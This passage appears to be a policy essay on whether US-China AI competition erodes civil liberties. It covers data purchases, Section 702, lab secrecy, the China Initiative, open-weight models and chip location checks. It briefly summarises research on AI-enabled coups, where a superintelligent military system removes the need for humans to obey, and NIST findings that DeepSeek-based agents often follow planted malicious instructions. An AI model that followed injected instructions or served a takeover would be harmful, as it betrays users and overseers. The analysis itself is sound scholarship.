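Limiting surveillance to what is lawful protects Americans less than it seems to, because agencies can buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have taken the view that the ruling doesn't apply when a data broker sells similar records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had bought location data on that understanding. In a letter published in January 2024, the National Security Agency confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic.

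AI makes such purchases more revealing. A broker's location file may contain only device numbers, but anyone with property and employment records can soon identify a phone's owner from where it spends every night and every weekday. Browsing data may also reveal the owner's religion, illnesses and politics. An analyst could always build such a profile of one person, but software that can match records and summarize the results can do it for millions, with no single step that clearly breaks the law.

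In April 2024, Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries. The House passed a bill the same month to stop American agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Rivalry with China therefore helped produce a privacy protection, although the law does not restrict the American government.

### From a list of prohibited uses to a general promise

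Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, came with a framework that listed prohibited uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone. They also had to keep a human involved in carrying out presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. Several prohibitions covered only "unlawful" conduct, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained at the time that the policy left agencies to police themselves.

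Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids using AI to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", censor speech or embed ideological bias, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is more critical and says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

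The difference matters most when a troubling practice is legal. Biden's framework prohibited some practices by name, whether or not a statute did. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little if agencies can legally buy data and build profiles from it. NSPM-11 told officials to write new rules for national security systems within 90 days, as consistent as possible with those for civilian agencies, and these rules could add safeguards beyond its general promise. It also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system the military depends on. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, subject to temporary waivers.

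Trump's memorandum faults America's "competitors" for using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", which resembles Amodei's case for competing. The public text never names China, and neither does the Pentagon strategy, which refers to "adversaries", but China is an obvious candidate for both terms. The strategy also says it follows Trump's AI Action Plan. The memorandum and the strategy both have classified annexes that may be more explicit.

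The omission still weakens the case for citing these texts as proof that China was the cause. It also suggests that the policies would stay in place if relations with Beijing improved. Officials can justify moving quickly by pointing to Iran, Russia or the pace of commercial AI, and neither document relaxes the rules if China falls behind.

### Section 702 and the warrant dispute

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008, when terrorism dominated security policy. The collection includes messages between those targets and people in the United States, and FBI agents can search it for an American's communications without a warrant.

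The Section 702 authority expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court authorizations remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court issued the latest one on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

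Supporters hope to renew the law sooner. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that "a very different 702" would emerge if supporters waited. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

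The Brennan Center opposes any renewal of Section 702 that doesn't protect Americans' private communications from warrantless access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, shares the position of *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let the law die. On November 12, the EFF and more than 25 other groups also asked Congress to stop agencies from buying data to get around the warrant rule (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The ACLU has long sought both reforms. It connected the wider debate to AI when it filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) with the Center for Democracy and Technology in support of Anthropic. The EFF joined a separate brief with the libertarian Cato Institute.

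Some measures of US surveillance have fallen during the rivalry, while others have risen. According to official figures, FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, still 94% below the 2022 level. Tighter FBI procedures, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, probably explain part of the decline. Over the same period, the number of foreign targets grew from about 246,000 to 349,823, creating more chances to collect Americans' messages by accident. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help with surveillance.

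Officials defend Section 702 mainly by citing threats other than China. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) lists spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers as targets. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Trump credited the law with military success in Venezuela and Iran. Some of the spies and hackers are surely Chinese, but the programme began for other reasons and would have defenders even if China were not a concern.

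### Europe's exemption without an American-style race

The European Union offers a comparison because its AI law exempts security agencies but does not aim for military dominance over China. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, preserves member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. The Act does apply if police use the same system against ordinary crime.

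The AI Act's national security exemption is based on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". That wording took effect in 2009. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, excluded only military systems. National governments added the national security exemption during negotiations in 2022. They already guarded this power closely against the EU and had reason to protect it regardless of China, though rivalry with China may have made some of them more attached to it.

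European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, two digital rights organizations, opposed the blanket exemption. They argued that a government could invoke national security to use systems the Act otherwise bans, including some forms of biometric surveillance, and that the companies supplying those systems would also escape the Act's safeguards. They also said the treaty did not require such a broad exemption. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2020 that governments could not avoid EU privacy law merely by citing national security when they ordered telecommunications companies to retain or hand over data.

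European intelligence agencies are still bound by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights despite the exemption. But the exemption shows that democracies weaken oversight of security agencies for reasons of sovereignty and institutional habit. A similar American exemption would therefore be poor evidence that competition with China weakens oversight, unless officials' decisions could be tied more directly to that competition.

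### Surveillance imports and the strength of institutions

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Andrew Kao, compares countries' purchases of surveillance AI with their political systems and the later condition of their institutions. The researchers assembled a database of 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries and separated facial recognition from other AI. Chinese companies accounted for 201 facial recognition deals, and American companies for 128.

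Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Imports were associated with democratic erosion in weak democracies but not in mature ones. That difference gives some support to defenders of competition, who say that strong institutions can contain dangerous tools.

The study shows only a correlation, however. A government that is already turning repressive may buy cameras because it fears protests, in which case the decline led to the purchase. The study also measures trade, but the United States builds much of its own surveillance technology. Nor does it test whether competing with China changes a democracy from within. A country's record as a mature democracy protects it only while its courts, legislature and watchdogs keep working.

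In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted to strengthen. This left the board without a quorum, and it no longer works normally. The removals fit Trump's wider effort to control independent agencies much better than they fit any strategy towards China.

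### Terrorism, immigration and sales

Counterterrorism explains many of the older surveillance powers and programmes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk, a programme that Congress ended in 2015. AI can make existing powers more intrusive even when legislators don't expand them, so recent growth in surveillance may result more from easier data analysis than from any new threat.

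Immigration enforcement explains much of what has changed since 2025 better than competition with China does. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, citing waste and fraud. In April, the tax authority agreed to give immigration officials information about people under deportation orders, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track their departures. The government did not cite China to justify any of these measures. They combine records about people inside the country, which is close to what civil libertarians fear the Pentagon will do.

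Companies have their own reasons to promote surveillance. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs taken from websites, won over American police departments with free trials and help in solving ordinary crimes. Vendors can sell such tools to local police without mentioning China. Citing competition with China becomes more useful to companies when a legislature proposes restrictions, as it was for Facebook in 2018.

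## Secrecy, open models and foreign researchers

Limits on research and computing are easier to attribute to competition with China than domestic surveillance is, because officials usually name China when they propose such limits. But several of the harshest limits are still only proposals, and the same competition has led the US government to promote open models.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

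Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to be decisive in war, and he thought American companies were guarding their work about as well as an ordinary software start-up. A spy could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because they are just a large file, and could also steal the methods behind the model, which an employee can memorize. Aschenbrenner estimated that the methods would be worth as much to China as making its computing cluster at least ten times larger.

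He wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, with researchers working in rooms built for classified material. Staff would need security clearances and face "constant monitoring" and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave." He thinks only the government can manage this, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison. He answers the objection that such security would slow research by arguing that working at 90% of full speed and keeping the results is better than having everything stolen.

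Theft is a real danger. Aschenbrenner cites the arrest of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer accused of taking AI secrets from Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. But Aschenbrenner underestimated the limits of secrecy. He thought China might get stuck without stolen American breakthroughs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Guarding the labs' buildings would not have prevented independent discovery or copying through a product that anyone can buy.

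Not all of the existing secrecy is about China. Aschenbrenner notes that the leading companies had already stopped publishing their advances. They had commercial reasons to, since their closest competitors were other American companies.

In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter, he predicts that the government will be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts. He doesn't think this requires nationalization, and suggests it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He calls this a forecast, though he also describes the project as the only sane option. So far the companies have not merged their efforts and still compete. The Pentagon has spent much of 2026 trying to exclude one of the best of them.

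### An AGI "Manhattan Project"

A congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, soon made a similar proposal. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX Rating". Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders first, so the government could get these supplies before civilian customers.

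The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests secrecy, but the recommendation doesn't mention it, and the commissioners never explained who would be allowed to know what. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch." Congress has not created the programme.

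The commissioners also offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published on his site Obsolete in November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked that claim against the full 793-page report. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the US race to build it. He also found basic errors, such as a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the US, although it turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the US had dozens.

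Lovely showed that the commissioners had not made their case, but he was careful not to claim that China wasn't racing. The success of Chinese companies since then doesn't prove the commissioners' case, because a company's ambition is different from a state programme. In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the writer Gwern Branwen relayed a report from Shanghai and Beijing that Chinese officials were content to let Americans make the breakthroughs and then catch up a few years later. If that is right, it weakens the case for a crash programme but strengthens the case for security, because a country that plans to copy has more to gain from theft.

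### Winning the race and losing the democracy

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument the main premises of the race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that whoever controlled it inside the United States, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would gain the same advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. A hurried, secret project would also give legislators and the public little chance to build in limits.

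Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this objection. He argues that private control is worse because it would leave such power with unelected executives. The American government, by contrast, has been restrained for centuries by courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. His argument against the executives is persuasive, but his faith in the generals is less persuasive because their refusal matters only while a government needs people to carry out its orders. A superintelligent military system could remove that need. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the system itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved to provide checks and balances, but leaves the details for "another day."

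If Chinese spies can get into the project, the United States gains little because China keeps pace. If secrecy holds, Beijing may attack the data centres before the work is finished, since it would expect to be helpless afterwards. Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend mutual restraint, and they model the choice between racing and holding back as a "trust dilemma". In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do so, and by racing if it doesn't. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did.

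The authors chose these numbers to illustrate an argument. The most contestable is the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which depends on their claims about war, loss of control and domestic tyranny. Someone who thinks the United States could win, keep control of the system and remain a democracy would put it above 10, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The authors also assume, without defending it, the uncertain premise that AI would give a decisive advantage. If AI adds to military power gradually, there is less to gain from winning a race and less danger of a coup.

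### What the Genesis Mission is

Trump's own "Manhattan Project" is much more modest. His executive order of November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the wartime project in "urgency and ambition" and describes a "race for global technology dominance," but it mentions neither China nor AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in a single platform, and to use that data to train AI models that can help researchers in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

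The Genesis Mission's stated aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve larger awards worth $159 million in total, for work such as simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes and mapping underground heat. These are ordinary research projects that use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence", and universities and national laboratories lead most of them. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are also contributing.

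The Institute for Progress, a think tank, complained that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26. It wanted a tighter focus so the programme could win support from Congress, but the 26 goals also show how little Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner imagined a project in which the government would take charge of the most advanced AI development, whereas Genesis leaves that to the companies and buys or borrows their tools.

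Genesis restricts access. The order requires the "highest standards of vetting" for users and collaborators, and compliance with classification and export-control rules. It also directs officials to look for opportunities to collaborate internationally and lists publications among the results to be reported each year. A foreign student may find it hard to get access to the platform, but much of the science should still appear in journals. Critics have worried more about funding. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

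### Researchers of Chinese origin

The clearest damage to openness came from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft, and has since abandoned. Many of its cases against academics instead concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or grants. The department never published a complete list of cases, so Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* assembled one in December 2021. They found 77 cases, only 19 of which included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Of the 148 defendants, 88% were of Chinese heritage, and 40 had been convicted or had pleaded guilty. Some of the others were still awaiting trial or were out of reach in China, so the conviction rate wasn't final.

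Several prosecutions of professors failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no sign of bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

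Yu Xie and colleagues measured the effect on scientists in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Among them, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving, though frightened or angry scientists may have been more likely to respond. The study also used the addresses on scientific papers to track departures by US-based scientists of Chinese descent, which rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. But departures were rising before the initiative began, China was offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere.

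Ruixue Jia and colleagues made a more useful comparison in the same journal in 2024. They found that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018, American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The pandemic and general trends in science would have affected both groups, so the gap is better evidence that the investigations, or the wider tension with China, reduced productivity.

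Neither study is specifically about AI, but AI is unusually exposed to this kind of loss. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. A policy meant to protect the United States would weaken it if it drove some of these researchers to China.

More recent rules are narrower, though visa policy has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". By August Trump, then negotiating over trade with Beijing, was saying 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. His 2020 order barring graduate students with links to China's military research remained in place. The $100,000 fee he imposed on new H-1B visas for skilled workers in September 2025 also makes it harder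 to hire foreign researchers, but he justified it mainly as a way to protect American jobs.

Funding agencies have added their own conditions. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health cut off institutions in China and other "countries of concern" from databases of sensitive health and genetic information. This made research less open but protected the privacy of the people in those databases. In October 2025 the National Science Foundation began requiring research-security training for the senior scientists on its grants. A stricter proposal, the SAFE Research Act, would have denied federal money to researchers who collaborate with institutions tied to foreign adversaries. The House put it in the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it in December 2025.

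Defenders of such rules are right that China steals research. Ding's conviction is one example, and in 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. But prosecutors caught Ding without a programme aimed at one country. They charged him under ordinary laws against espionage and theft, two years after the China Initiative had ended.

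### Chinese and American open-weight models

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology and joint research with Chinese institutions. Downloading a Chinese model might have counted as importing it, and the penalties included up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

The dangers that politicians group together under "Chinese AI" call for different remedies. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their questions to servers in China, which is a clear privacy problem. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers sends DeepSeek nothing, but it may still face censored answers, weaker protection against hackers or hidden behaviour. In September 2025, government testers at NIST reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely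 than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That is a good reason to test models before using them for sensitive work, but it doesn't justify prosecuting a student who wants to study one.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead encourages American developers to release open models, on the grounds that these could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". Commercial pressure from China also encouraged openness. Days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

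Two House Republican committee chairs combined both approaches in a report on November 20, 2026. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they found that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had all adopted Chinese models. They warned that removing the models later could take years. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. Their recommendations are not binding, and they are much narrower than Hawley's bill because most private users could still choose any model.

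The government has begun to supply its own alternative. Argonne National Laboratory describes plans for a family of American open-weight models under the Genesis Mission, starting with Genesis-Science-1. The laboratory says institutions with strict security requirements benefit from holding and running a model themselves. Being able to do this also makes Chinese open models attractive to American companies.

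Openness also has risks, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. A critic may therefore oppose releasing a dangerous American model for reasons unrelated to China, but the race with China is now often an argument for release.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but they can still rent them over the internet. Know-your-customer rules, like those banks follow, would require cloud providers to find out who is renting. Trump first ordered such rules in January 2021, the day before he left office, mainly because foreign hackers were using American servers. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models that hackers could misuse.

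The Commerce Department proposed a detailed version of the rule in January 2024. Providers would record foreign customers' names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from, and keep the records for two years after an account closed. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but a provider can't know who is foreign without checking everyone, so Americans would have to identify themselves too.

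This would create a large new store of identity records, which hackers could steal. It would also make it harder for people with good reasons to rent servers anonymously, such as dissidents who run tools to evade censorship. In the United States, investigators can already obtain most of these details from a provider with a subpoena, without showing a judge probable cause. Requiring providers to collect more of them would therefore give the government easier access to more people's identities, even if officials never asked for the records in bulk.

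The department did not complete the rule before Biden left office, and Trump revoked the order behind its AI reporting requirement. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill, which still needed the Senate's approval, would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to chips that foreigners use remotely. Cloud companies could hardly comply with such controls without knowing who their customers were, though the bill itself doesn't order identity checks.

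A narrower rule would do less damage. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, so officials could require checks only on customers who rent computing power on that scale, and exempt anyone who runs a website or a small experiment.

### Location checks on chips

Smugglers have also shipped banned chips to China through third countries. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The AI Action Plan recommends exploring the same idea.

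One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer. Using several servers can narrow the location to a country or region, though long cable routes and slow networks make the estimate less precise.

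Such a check would collect a chip's identity, its rough location and the time. It would reveal much about a data centre's owner but very little about its users, so it threatens privacy far less than identity checks do. The risk increases if a law covers powerful graphics cards in people's homes, or if officials later ask for more precise tracking, reports on what a chip is computing or a way to switch it off. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that "kill switches" and built-in back doors would give hackers a way in. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspicions that its chips already contained them.

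But a location check doesn't require a kill switch. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets customers track their chips, partly by timing the chips' communication with Nvidia's servers. Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act.

Some researchers support these tools for reasons unrelated to beating China. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 that know-your-customer checks on the largest users of computing power would help governments notice dangerous AI development, whoever was behind it. Location checks could also support the kind of agreement Katzke and Futerman favour, in which two countries promise not to build superintelligence, because each country would need to know where the other's chips are.
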